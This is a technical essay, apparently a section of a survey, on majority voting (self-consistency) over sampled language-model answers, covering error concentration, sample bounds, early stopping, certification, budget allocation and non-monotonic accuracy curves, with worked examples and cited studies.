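Answers on AIME, the mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a mistaken solution can end at any of 999 wrong values. On GPQA Diamond, the four-option science test, every wrong answer is one of three letters, so at least one of those letters gets a third or more of the wrong votes. If a calculation gives a value that is not among the options, the model still has to pick a letter, and its mistake adds a vote for a wrong option.

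On a four-option question, the right answer cannot be the single most common answer unless its probability is above 25%. On AIME it can lead with far less. If the right answer has a probability of 5% and no two wrong samples agree, then by the upper bound above, applied to fresh samples, a vote over 100 samples is right 96% of the time. With the same 5% on a four-option question, some wrong answer has a probability of at least 31.7%.

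*Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes the opposite claim, that voting suits small sets of answers and breaks down on large ones because the votes scatter. It estimates that 20 voters choosing from a large set have about a 0.1% chance of producing a majority. But that calculation assumes the votes spread almost evenly over all the answers, including the right one, and requires more than half of the votes to agree. Under plurality voting, scattered wrong votes help, as long as correct solutions repeat the same answer. If the model doesn't tend to repeat the right answer, voting helps little in any format.

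In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how much wrong answers scatter. The study drew eight samples per question from two sizes of Qwen3, each with its reasoning mode on and off. For each question with at least two wrong samples, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, picked at random, gave the same answer. The table shows the lowest and highest of the four configurations' averages.

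| Test | Possible answers | Chance that two wrong samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 1,000 whole numbers | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| MATH-500 | open-ended | 0.30 to 0.51 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 options | 0.61 to 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 options | 0.59 to 0.77 |

These figures limit how common a wrong answer can be. If one wrong answer gets a share $m$ of the wrong votes, two wrong samples agree on it with probability $m^2$, so $m$ can be no more than the square root of the chance that two wrong samples agree at all. On a question where that chance is 0.2, no wrong answer gets more than 45% of the wrong votes, and a right answer with a probability above 31% is certain to be the modal answer. Where the chance is 0.65, the right answer needs a probability of almost 45% for the same guarantee.

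The number of possible answers explains only part of the pattern. Wrong answers matched about as often with ten options as with four, perhaps because test writers choose wrong options that look plausible. If wrong answers on AIME were evenly spread, two would match only about once in a thousand times, and even the lowest figure in the table is about a hundred times that. The tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the table does not isolate the effect of format.

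On GPQA Diamond, Bahuguna found that single samples from two small models were right 34% and 27% of the time on average, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of questions for one model and 66% for the other, although it slightly raised average accuracy for both.

### A mistake that many solutions share

Sampled answers to a mathematics problem can agree on a wrong answer even when there are a thousand possible answers. Suppose one of the ten steps in the earlier model is to count the different necklaces someone could make from six different beads. There are 720 ways to order the beads. A necklace looks the same after any of six rotations, and it can also be turned over, so the right number is 720/12, or 60. Counting only the rotations gives the wrong number, 720/6, or 120.

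If 55% of solutions make this slip, and each of the other nine steps is still correct 90% of the time, then

$$P(\text{right answer})=0.9^9\times0.45=17.4\%,$$

$$P(\text{answer with only this slip})=0.9^9\times0.55=21.3\%.$$

The other mistakes still lead to many different answers, none with a probability above 2.4%. But solutions whose only mistake is the necklace slip all reach the same wrong answer, for the same reason that fully correct solutions agree. As samples are added, the vote settles on that wrong answer.

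The outcome depends on whether more than half of the solutions make the slip, so the vote is now a two-option choice like Condorcet's, between making the slip and avoiding it. Mistakes at the other nine steps reduce both answers' shares of the samples by the same proportion. If each of those steps were correct 99% of the time, the right answer's share would rise to 41.1% and the wrong answer's to 50.2%. A single sample would be much more likely to be right, but the vote would still settle on the wrong answer.

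Samples can share a wrong answer. On one problem from the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the wrong answer, 2, more often than the correct answer, 4. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* also reports that wrong answers cluster on preferred values on both AIME and GPQA Diamond.

### Why more varied samples may not help the vote

More varied samples might be less likely to share a mistake. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, by Wang and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason why varied prompts improve coverage, provided that the prompts differ in how often they succeed on a given question and that each does nearly as well as the original across the whole set of questions.

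Suppose samples from one prompt answer question X correctly 20% of the time and question Y never, while samples from another prompt do the reverse. Ten samples from either prompt have an 89.3% chance of including a correct answer to one question and no chance for the other, so average coverage is 44.6%. If each sample instead uses one of the two prompts at random, it has a 10% chance of being right on either question, and coverage over ten samples rises to 65.1% on both. The average accuracy of a single sample is 10% in both cases.

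The experiments fit this account. The varied prompts that raised coverage on MATH also raised it on other tests, from 78.5% to 87.0% on MMLU-Pro and from 90.9% to 95.1% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Adding relevant ideas to the prompts helped, but adding unrelated text, such as ideas for baking recipes, or repeating the question word for word did not.

The result of a vote depends on the average of the answer distributions that the prompts produce. If both prompts give the same wrong answer to question X at least half of the time, that answer also makes up at least half of the mixed samples and wins the vote, even though coverage has improved. This may be why Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain from varied prompts when they chose answers by voting.

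Variety helps the vote when it splits the wrong samples among different answers. On question C, the right answer has 30% of the samples and the main wrong answer has 50%. Suppose a second prompt also gives the right answer 30% of the time, but gives a different main wrong answer 50% of the time. In an equal mixture of the two prompts, the right answer keeps its 30% while each main wrong answer falls to about 25%. The right answer now wins, even though coverage is unchanged.

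## When no answer clearly leads

The right answer to question A leads by 30 percentage points, and a vote over fewer than 30 samples picks it 95% of the time. The right answer to question B leads by only 2 points, so a vote needs thousands of samples to be as reliable. The number of samples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the lead, so halving the lead roughly quadruples it.

### How many samples a narrow lead takes

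To compare the modal answer with one rival, we can score each sample +1 if it gives the modal answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The total over $K$ samples is the modal answer's lead in votes, and the expected score per sample is the margin, $\gamma$. The rival can tie or overtake the modal answer only if the average score falls at least $\gamma$ below its expected value. For independent scores between −1 and +1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of this is at most $e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$.

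Every other rival is at least as far behind, so the same limit applies to each of them. Adding the limits for all the rivals, when there are $n$ possible answers, gives

$$P(\text{vote returns the modal answer})\;\ge\;1-(n-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}.$$

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) derive this bound, along with several tighter ones, in *Certified Self-Consistency*. This bound guarantees only that the vote matches the modal answer, though they describe it as a guarantee that the vote is "correct".

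The bound is cautious because it holds for every answer distribution with the given margin. A normal approximation gives a more realistic figure. If the two leading answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, each score has variance $\sigma^2=p_1+p_2-\gamma^2$. Over many samples, the lead is roughly normal with mean $K\gamma$ and variance $K\sigma^2$, so

$$P(\text{modal answer is ahead of the rival})\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt K}{\sigma}\right),$$

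where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This reaches 95% when the fraction in brackets is 1.645, or

$$K\approx\frac{1.645^2\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

On question B, $\sigma^2=0.32+0.30-0.0004=0.6196$, which gives about 4,200 samples. Setting the bound's error term for one rival to 5% gives $K=2\ln 20/0.0004$, or about 15,000. Question A has six equally strong rivals, so each one's chance of catching up has to be below a sixth of 5%.

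| Question | Modal answer | Margin | Samples for 95%, normal approximation | Samples for 95%, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (six rivals) | right | 30 points | 27 | 107 |
| C (closest rival) | wrong | 20 points | 52 | 150 |
| B (closest rival) | right | 2 points | about 4,200 | about 15,000 |

For question C, these are the numbers of samples after which the vote returns the wrong answer 95% of the time.

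The factor $n-1$ can make the bound much too pessimistic. If question B came from AIME, with 1,000 possible answers, the formula would require about 50,000 samples. But nearly all of those answers would be about 30 points behind the leader, and after a few hundred samples they would have almost no chance of winning. Giving each rival a term based on its own distance from the leader brings the figure back to about 15,000.

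#### Two causes of a narrow lead

Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, describe two ways in which a question can be hard. It can be deceptive, so that one wrong answer attracts many samples, or bewildering, so that many samples scatter over other wrong answers. Let $\eta$ be the share of samples that scatter, and $\delta$ the main wrong answer's share of the rest. The margin is then $(1-\eta)\,|1-2\delta|$, and the normal approximation becomes

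$$K\approx1.645^2\left[\frac{1}{(1-\eta)(1-2\delta)^2}-1\right].$$

A sample that gives some third answer provides no information about which of the two leading answers is more probable. The vote needs about twice as many samples in total if the share that give either leading answer is halved, and about four times as many if the gap between the two leaders, as a fraction of those samples, is halved.

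On question B, $\eta$ is 0.38 and $\delta$ is 0.484. Removing all the scattered answers while keeping the ratio between the two leading answers would lower the number of samples needed from about 4,200 to about 2,600, so most of the difficulty comes from the close rival answer.

### Ties and changing winners

The table shows results for question B at four budgets, with ties broken at random. The last column is the chance that two separate votes of the same size return different answers.

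| Samples | Chance that the two leaders tie | Chance that the right answer wins | Chance that two votes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 5% | 60% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 79% | 33% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | 99% | 1% |

As more answers are sampled, exact ties soon become rare, but the winner remains unstable for much longer. With 100 samples, one answer usually wins outright, yet repeating the whole vote gives a different winner almost half the time. A lead of three votes out of 100 is little reason to think that the leader is the model's most probable answer.

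The tie-breaking rule matters most when few answers are sampled. With ten samples on question B, always breaking ties in favour of the main wrong answer would reduce the right answer's chance of winning by about 8 percentage points compared with tossing a coin. With 100 samples, the reduction would be about 2.5 points.

*Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes ProFees, a system that assigns billing codes to medical visits. It runs a classifier several times in parallel and takes a vote on each part of the assessment to make the output more consistent. If no option has a majority, it takes the first prediction in the sorted list. This rule gives the same result for the same votes, but a new set of votes can still produce a different winner. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues instead treat a tie between the right answer and the main wrong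 one as "no consensus" and return nothing.

### Why a whole dataset converges slowly

If a model gives one answer to a question more often than any other, the chance that the vote picks a different answer falls exponentially as samples are added. Averaged over a dataset, this error can fall much more slowly, because on some questions the top two answers are almost equally likely.

With $K$ samples, the lead per sample varies randomly by about $1/\sqrt K$. Voting settles questions with margins much larger than this but is still close to a coin toss on those with smaller margins. If margins are spread evenly near zero, the fraction of unsettled questions is proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, so halving the average error takes four times as many samples.

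The table compares one question that has a 10-point margin with a dataset whose margins are spread evenly between 0 and 100 points. It uses the normal approximation with one rival and $\sigma=0.8$. The error is the chance that the vote does not return the modal answer.

| Samples per question | Error on one question | Average error on the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| 400 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
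| 1,600 | under 0.0001% | 0.8% |

Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, developed this theory in a paper that appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. They show that the error on one question falls roughly as $e^{-rK}$, where

$$r=\left(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2}\right)^2.$$

(They call $r$ the margin, although it differs from $p_1-p_2$.) The rate is 0.1 for question A and 0.0003 for question B. If $f(r)$ is the density of these rates across a dataset, the average error is

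$$\int_0^1 e^{-rK}f(r)\,dr.$$

For close rivals, $r$ is roughly proportional to $\gamma^2$. If the margins are evenly spread, $f(r)$ is therefore proportional to $r^{-1/2}$ near zero, and the integral is proportional to $K^{-1/2}$. A relationship like this, where error is proportional to a fixed power of $K$, is called a power law.

Feng and colleagues prove that the exponent is −1/2 if all possible pairs of leading probabilities are equally common, or if high-confidence questions are more common than low-confidence ones. Convergence is faster when narrow margins are rare, but it is still not exponential. For example, if the density of questions is proportional to $r^n$, the error falls as $K^{-n-1/2}$.

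To test the theory, the researchers generated 100 answers to each question from GSM8K, MATH, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, using three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. They treated the 100 answers as the true distribution and drew simulated votes from it. In the four combinations of model and test that they highlight, the measured convergence rate on each question correlated with $r$, with coefficients between 0.86 and 1.00.

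Across questions whose most common answer was right, the error closely followed a power law, but the fit was weaker where the most common answer was wrong. Error on the full free-response tests also followed a power law. On multiple-choice tests, error often rose and fell because accuracy improved on some questions and worsened on others.

The simulation cannot show how far the power law extends. With 100 stored answers, the smallest margin above zero is one percentage point, so the simulation omits the narrower margins that would matter at very large budgets. A hundred samples are also too few to identify the modal answer reliably on a question like B, where they give the wrong one 40% of the time.

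### When the right answer appears too late

With a fixed budget, a right answer can lose because it first appears when too few samples remain. Suppose it has one vote, a wrong answer has five, and three samples are left. Even if all three are right, it loses 5–4. *From Discovery to Decision* gives the exact condition for when the right answer can still win. There must be at least as many samples left as the votes it needs to draw level with every rival and pass any that would win a tie.

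As sampling continues, new answers may appear, but the set of answers that can still win can only shrink. Once an answer can no longer win with the remaining samples, it cannot recover unless the budget is increased.

The experiments covered votes of 16 samples by several small models. In 553 of 2,000 votes on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the right answer appeared but lost. It first appeared too late to win in only 74 of these. By the twelfth sample it could no longer win in 311, and before the last sample it could no longer win in 507. Across all the 16-sample experiments, the right answer could still have won when it first appeared in 81% to 98% of such losses. Late discovery therefore explains a minority of the losses, and in most cases the right answer appeared early enough to win but a wrong one collected more votes.

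A late first appearance also suggests that an answer is uncommon. An answer with a 40% probability has a 1.7% chance of being absent from the first eight samples, compared with 43% for an answer with a 10% probability. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school word problems, right answers that first appeared after the eighth sample won in 41 of 219 cases. On the MMLU-Pro questions, they won in none of 120 cases, although in 46 of those cases enough samples remained for them to win.

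Drawing more samples gives an answer that first appears late more chances to gain votes, but the other answers gain votes too. Extra samples therefore reliably help a late answer win only if it is the model's most likely answer.

### Stopping early

Drawing the same number of samples for every question wastes samples on easy ones, as *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) notes. Several methods instead draw samples one at a time and stop once the votes agree enough.

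The safest rule is to stop when the remaining samples cannot change the winner. *From Discovery to Decision* calls this locking. The leader must be ahead of every rival by at least the number of samples left, or by one more than that if the rival would win a tie. Where the possible answers are unknown, the leader also needs more votes than there are samples left, in case those samples all give the same new answer.

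Locking always returns the same answer as the full vote, right or wrong. With a budget of 16, it saved 28% of samples on MMLU-Pro and 30% on GSM-Symbolic. After $N$ samples the lead is about $N\gamma$, so the rule stops when $N\gamma$ reaches $K-N$. This happens at $N=K/(1+\gamma)$, and the fraction saved is therefore

$$\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

For large budgets, the saving is 23% on question A, 17% on C and 2% on B. The saving can never exceed one half, because the lead is at most the number of samples drawn so far, so it cannot match the number left until half of the budget is used.

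#### Stopping on statistical evidence

Larger savings require accepting some risk that further samples would have changed the result. Feng and colleagues describe the rule that Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023 under the name adaptive self-consistency. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the vote counts of the two leading answers. Starting from a uniform prior on how the two answers split their votes, the rule calculates the probability that the current runner-up is really the more common answer:

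$$\int_0^{1/2}\text{Beta}(x;\,n_1+1,\,n_2+1)\,dx.$$

Sampling stops when the estimated probability that the runner-up is actually the more likely answer falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5%, a score of 4–0 is enough (3.1%), but 5–1 is not (6.3%).

A related method, early-stopping self-consistency, draws samples in small batches and stops when every answer in a batch is the same.

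Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, extend the Bayesian approach to all the answers seen so far and leave some probability for answers that have not yet appeared. They estimate the probability $P$ that the current leader is the modal answer by drawing 1,000 possible answer distributions that fit the votes. If $s$ different answers have appeared, the rule stops when

$$s\,\frac{P}{1-P}$$

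reaches a chosen level, or when the budget runs out. This quantity approximates a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the votes favour the leader being the modal answer.

On MATH-500 with gpt-oss-20b, an average of three samples per question matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed 100. The amount of generated text fell by a smaller proportion than the number of samples, because the method stops early mostly on easy questions, which tend to have short responses. Komiyama and colleagues also prove that the method finds the model's most likely answer as its evidence threshold and sample limit grow, provided that no answers tie for first place.

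*From Discovery to Decision* found that locking shortened the total waiting time by 26% to 37% when samples came one after another. Generating all 16 in parallel was still faster, though it used every sample.

### Certifying the modal answer

Checking the votes after every sample creates more chances for a temporary lead to look convincing. If two answers were equally likely, the Beta rule above would still stop and return one of them, given enough samples.

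Cordero-Encinar and Duncan designed the Martingale Majority Certificate to avoid this. It works like a series of bets at even odds. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the next sample to go to either the current leader or the runner-up will go to the leader. If the leader is not more probable, the bets have no expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's money *ever* reaches $1/\varepsilon$ is then at most $\varepsilon$, however often anyone checks. With $\varepsilon=5\%$, the target is 20 units.

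The method runs two such tests at once and stops when both reach the target:

- the leader against the runner-up;
- the leader against all the remaining answers combined.

Passing both tests is evidence that no other answer, including one that has not yet appeared, is more probable than the leader. But the test against the remaining answers is stricter than a plurality vote requires, because it compares the leader with all the answers except the runner-up combined. On question A, the leader has 40% and those answers total 50%. On question B, the figures are 32% and 38%. The method therefore has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of ever stopping on either question, even though the right answer is the most probable one on both.

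Question C passes both tests, since its leading answer has 50%, the runner-up 30% and the rest 20%. By Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's approximation for the expected number of samples,

$$K\approx\frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac1\varepsilon,$$

certification takes about 120 samples at $\varepsilon=5\%$. Of the three questions, the basic method would reliably certify only the one where the modal answer is wrong. A version that tracks more runners-up separately can certify question A too, but it would still certify the wrong answer to C.

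On MATH-500, with a budget of 100 samples and $\varepsilon=10\%$, the method used an average of 74.9 samples with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 86.5 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Voting accuracy was almost the same as with the full budget, at about 62% and 37%. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 40% reduced the averages only to 73.1 and 81.8, perhaps because the leading answer on many questions had fewer votes than all other answers combined. With a budget of ten samples and $\varepsilon=10\%$, the method used at most 3% fewer samples than the budget allowed.

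*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the leader beat the other answers combined. The user names a target answer before drawing the samples, and the method tests whether it is the most probable one. It compares the target with its closest observed rival, and separately checks that the target is more probable than any answer that has not yet appeared. After 100 samples, with an overall error limit of 5%, the method can rule out the possibility that any unseen answer has a probability above 6.6%. It could therefore eventually certify the right answer to question A or B.

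Even so, Ota and colleagues prove that no method with the same guarantee can avoid the cost of a narrow margin. For a target with probability $p$, the average number of samples in the hardest cases must be at least a constant times

$$\ln\frac1\varepsilon\left(\frac{p}{\gamma^2}+\frac1p\right).$$

They also state that identifying the modal answer is a different guarantee from identifying the correct one.

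#### Widening the margin by training

Another way to reduce the number of samples is to train the model to give the same answer more often. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan did this with a reward based on how clearly the leading answer beat the runner-up, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. After training, the average number of samples needed to certify an answer on MATH-500 fell from 74.9 to 67.2 for the 7B model and from 86.5 to 61.2 for the 1.5B model.

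In their theory, this training makes the most common answer to each question more common, so the same answer wins by a wider margin. Yet voting accuracy with 100 samples rose from 62.2% to 85.6% for the larger model and from 36.6% to 81.2% for the smaller one. For accuracy to rise this much, the winning answer must have changed on many questions, so the training did more than make already leading answers more common.

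### Moving samples to uncertain questions

When a user has many questions and a fixed total budget, samples saved on easy questions can go to harder ones. Feng and colleagues first worked out the best allocation for someone who already knows the convergence rate $r$ of every question. It gives more samples to questions that converge more slowly, but none to questions below a certain rate, because those samples would reduce the total error more elsewhere. For a dataset whose error normally falls as $K^{-1/2}$, this allocation makes it fall roughly as $K^{-1}$, where $K$ is now the average number of samples per question.

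Nobody knows these rates in advance, so their method, Blend-ASC, estimates uncertainty from the votes as they arrive. It ranks the questions by both the Beta rule described above and a more cautious test designed for repeated checking. Each new sample goes to the question with the lowest combined confidence. The Beta ranking has the most weight at the start, and the cautious test gradually replaces it. The method skips any question that has already had more than 16 times the average number of samples.

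At a temperature of 0.8, Blend-ASC needed about a seventh as many samples as ordinary voting to reach the same error. With Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, for example, it needed an average of 11 samples per question to match ordinary voting with 64. At a temperature of 1.0, it needed between a quarter and a third as many samples as ordinary voting. But Feng and colleagues measured these reductions only on questions whose modal answer was right. On other questions, Blend-ASC would only reach the wrong answer with fewer samples.

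*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) uses a simpler rule. Every question gets two samples. Sampling stops for the questions whose two answers agree, and the rest of the budget is split equally among the others. For example, with four questions and 16 samples, if two questions stop after two samples each, the other two get six each, including their first two.

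Across five models and five benchmarks, this raised average accuracy by 2.3 points over giving every question the same number of samples. The table shows average accuracy for three of the models, with a budget of four samples per question.

| Model | Equal allocation | Adaptive self-consistency | Nguyen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.0% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.5% | 47.0% | 47.9% |
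| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 61.8% | 62.9% |

Nguyen also tested *PETS*, a method from ICML 2026 that uses a warm-up stage to decide how many samples each question gets. At this small budget, it scored lower than equal allocation for all three models in the table.

Two matching samples are weak evidence, however. On question A, the first two samples agree 22% of the time, and in 27% of those cases they agree on a wrong answer, which a larger vote would probably have corrected. On question C, they are wrong about three quarters of the time when they agree. Nguyen's formula for dividing the budget also aims to maximise coverage, which is only a proxy for voting accuracy. The gains suggest the rule works well on average at small budgets, where the benefit of extra samples for disputed questions outweighs the harm from accepting two matching wrong answers.

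### Refusing to answer

If the margin is too narrow for the budget, the remaining option is to return no answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, combine this with early stopping. Their method keeps a running estimate of the margin and of its uncertainty, and leads to one of three results:

- **Early stop.** If the margin is clearly above a chosen threshold, the method continues only until several samples in a row give the same answer, then returns the overall winner.
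- **Full vote.** If the margin is less clear, the method takes a cautious estimate of it and uses the Hoeffding bound to check whether the remaining samples could identify the modal answer reliably enough. If so, it uses them all and takes a vote.
- **Refusal.** Otherwise, it reports that it cannot reach the required reliability within the budget.

The check for a full vote is very strict at small budgets. Even with eight samples left and only one rival, the bound reaches 95% reliability only if the estimated margin is at least 87 points. Liu and colleagues report that none of their experiments reached the full-vote branch, so the method either stopped early or refused.

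One version of the method has proven upper limits on its error rates, but it needs more samples than were available in the language-model experiments. Liu and colleagues therefore used a version with a looser estimate of uncertainty and no proven limits on error. They tested it on 16 stored responses per question from Qwen2.5-7B.

On GSM8K, the method used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight, but it left 18.8% of the questions unanswered. It therefore used about 7.7 samples per answered question instead of 8, so most of the apparent saving comes from answering fewer questions. On MATH, accuracy on the answered questions rose to 82.5%, but the method left half of the difficult questions unanswered.

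Refusal can improve accuracy in this way because margins tend to be narrower on questions that are hard for the model. But it also discards right answers that lead only slightly, as on question B. It doesn't help on a question like C, because a few hundred samples are enough to certify a 20-point margin, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies a wrong modal answer with the same confidence as a right one.

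## Why accuracy on a set of questions can rise and then fall

More votes raise accuracy on questions where the model's most likely answer is right and lower it on questions where that answer is wrong. If the gains come quickly and the losses slowly, average accuracy rises over the first few samples and then falls as more are added.

### The GPT-3.5 curves

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this pattern in answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They asked it each question 400 times at a temperature of 0.1. To simulate a vote of a given size, they drew that many answers at random from each question's 400, with replacement, and averaged the results of 1,000 such votes. The multiple-choice questions came from four sources: 151 high-school physics questions from MMLU, 817 questions from TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), all 198 from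 GPQA Diamond, and 500 claims to fact-check from AVERITEC.

Accuracy on the physics questions first rose and then fell as Chen and colleagues added votes. Accuracy on AVERITEC did the same between 2 and 1,000 votes. Chen and colleagues call a question easy if a large enough vote gets it right, and difficult otherwise. About 53% of the physics questions were easy. Accuracy rose on those and fell on the other 47%.

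For the AVERITEC claim that forty percent of Iowa's energy resources are renewable, GPT-3.5 picked the right verdict 67% of the time, so larger votes return it more reliably. For another AVERITEC claim, that all US ballots arriving after election day will be thrown out, GPT-3.5 correctly rejected the claim 34% of the time but answered that there was not enough evidence 56% of the time, so larger votes return that wrong verdict.

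Chen and colleagues also tried a filter in which, before the vote, the model reviews each answer and discards those it labels wrong. With the filter, accuracy still rose and then fell on AVERITEC, but fell and then rose on the physics questions.

### What two more votes change

For a question with only two possible answers, the effect of extra votes has an exact formula. Let $p$ be the chance that one sample is right. Start with an odd number of votes, $2m-1$, and add two more. They turn a wrong result into a right one only if the right answer was one vote behind and both new votes are right. They turn a right result into a wrong one only if the right answer was one vote ahead and both new votes are wrong. The change in accuracy is the first probability minus the second:

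$$\binom{2m-1}{m-1}p^{m-1}(1-p)^{m}\,p^2-\binom{2m-1}{m}p^{m}(1-p)^{m-1}(1-p)^2=\binom{2m-1}{m}\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^m(2p-1).$$

As samples are added, accuracy on a single two-option question rises if the factor $2p-1$ is positive ($p$ above one half) and falls if it is negative ($p$ below one half), so it never switches direction. The factor $(p(1-p))^m$ controls how long the changes last. Since $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$, accuracy on questions with $p$ near one half keeps changing long after accuracy on the others has settled.

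Suppose that $p$ is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the other half.

| Votes | Accuracy where $p=0.9$ | Accuracy where $p=0.4$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 64.4% |
| 21 | 100.0% | 17.4% | 58.7% |
| 101 | 100.0% | about 2% | about 51% |

Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 7.2 points on the first half of the questions and lowers it by 4.8 on the second, so the average rises. The next two votes add only 1.9 points on the first half, where there is little left to gain, and lose 3.5 on the second. The losses continue to exceed the gains as more votes are added, so average accuracy peaks at three samples and then falls towards 50%.

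### Which way a curve turns

The same reasoning covers any mixture of two kinds of question. Let a fraction $\alpha$ of the questions have success rate $p_1$, above one half, and let the rest have success rate $p_2$, below one half. Write $r_1=p_1(1-p_1)$ and $r_2=p_2(1-p_2)$. The average rises at step $m$ if

$$\alpha(2p_1-1)\,r_1^{\,m}>(1-\alpha)(1-2p_2)\,r_2^{\,m}.$$

As $m$ grows, the side with the larger $r$ wins. When $p_1+p_2>1$, the difficult questions are closer to a coin toss, so $r_2$ is larger and losses dominate in the end. When $p_1+p_2<1$, the easy questions are closer to a coin toss, and gains dominate in the end. The first step is flat when $\alpha$ equals

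$$\alpha_0=\frac{r_2(1-2p_2)}{r_1(2p_1-1)+r_2(1-2p_2)}.$$

The shape of the curve then depends on two comparisons.

| | More easy questions than $\alpha_0$ | Fewer easy questions than $\alpha_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult questions closer to a coin toss ($p_1+p_2>1$) | rises, then falls | falls throughout |
| Easy questions closer to a coin toss ($p_1+p_2<1$) | rises throughout | falls, then rises |

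Chen and colleagues give different conditions in Theorem 2, in both the preprint and the NeurIPS version. They state that when $p_1+p_2>1$, accuracy keeps rising if $\alpha$ is at least $\alpha_0$, and rises then falls if $\alpha$ is smaller. The mixture in the table above is a counterexample. It has $p_1+p_2=1.3$ and $\alpha_0=40\%$, and half of its questions are easy, yet its accuracy peaks at three votes. The mistake is in the proof, which takes $r_1/r_2$ to be greater than 1 when $p_1+p_2>1$, although it is less than 1.

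Chen and colleagues' simulations match the corrected conditions. With 60% easy questions, $p_1=0.85$ and $p_2=0.4$, the printed theorem predicts a steady rise, but they found that five votes were best. With 40% easy questions, $p_1=0.65$ and $p_2=0.4$, it predicts a rise and then a fall, but they found that one vote was best. The curve falls from the start because the share of easy questions is below $\alpha_0$, which is 41%.

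Their formula for the best budget is also sound once it has the right condition attached. For a curve that rises and then falls, let

$$M=\frac{\ln\dfrac{\alpha(2p_1-1)}{(1-\alpha)(1-2p_2)}}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

Accuracy rises at every step with $m<M$, so it peaks at $2\lfloor M\rfloor+1$ votes. The half-and-half mixture has $M=1.41$, so its accuracy peaks at three votes. With a larger share of easy questions, the peak comes at a larger number of votes. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* gives an example with the same two success rates and 70% easy questions. Accuracy starts at 75%, peaks at 78.9% with five votes and then falls towards 70%.

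With more than two levels of difficulty, curves can turn more than once. The same paper constructs a set of two-option questions whose accuracy changes direction infinitely often, though the rises and falls total no more than 50 percentage points. Real benchmarks are unlikely to behave this way. As more answers are sampled, further changes in accuracy depend more heavily on the questions closest to a coin toss, which are also the hardest to classify from a few samples.

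#### One question can rise and fall too

Voting accuracy can rise and then fall even on a single question if it has many possible answers. Suppose question B's two leading answers were swapped, so that the right answer had 30% of the samples and the main wrong answer had 32%. A single sample would be right 30% of the time. A vote over ten samples would be right about 47% of the time, because the thinly spread answers would rarely win and the two leaders would have nearly equal chances. With more samples, the wrong answer's small lead would make it increasingly likely to win, and accuracy would fall to about 40% with 100 samples, 21% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

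Voting can therefore still help at the sample counts people use, even when the model's most likely answer is wrong. On this question, it helps with anywhere from three to a few hundred samples.

### Most questions can get worse while the average improves

A benchmark's average can also hide what happens to individual questions. Bahuguna measured this on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models that do not reason at length before answering. He defines voting as *backfiring* on a question when a vote over 64 samples is less accurate than a single sample.

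| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting backfires | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 49.5% to 63.6% | 59.1% to 71.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, 64 samples | 36.9% | 31.3% |

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average if the total gain on the rest is larger. For example, say the most likely answer is wrong on 60% of questions, where a single sample is correct with probability $p=0.2$, and right on the other 40%, where $p=0.6$. One sample scores 36% on average. A large vote scores 40%, because it gets all of the second group right and none of the first.

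Voting can lower accuracy on a question by less than 50 points, because a wrong answer can be the most common only if the right one has less than half of the samples. On a four-option question, voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points, because the right answer can be the most common with little more than a quarter of the samples. Bahuguna's most extreme results were close to these limits, but within them. The largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

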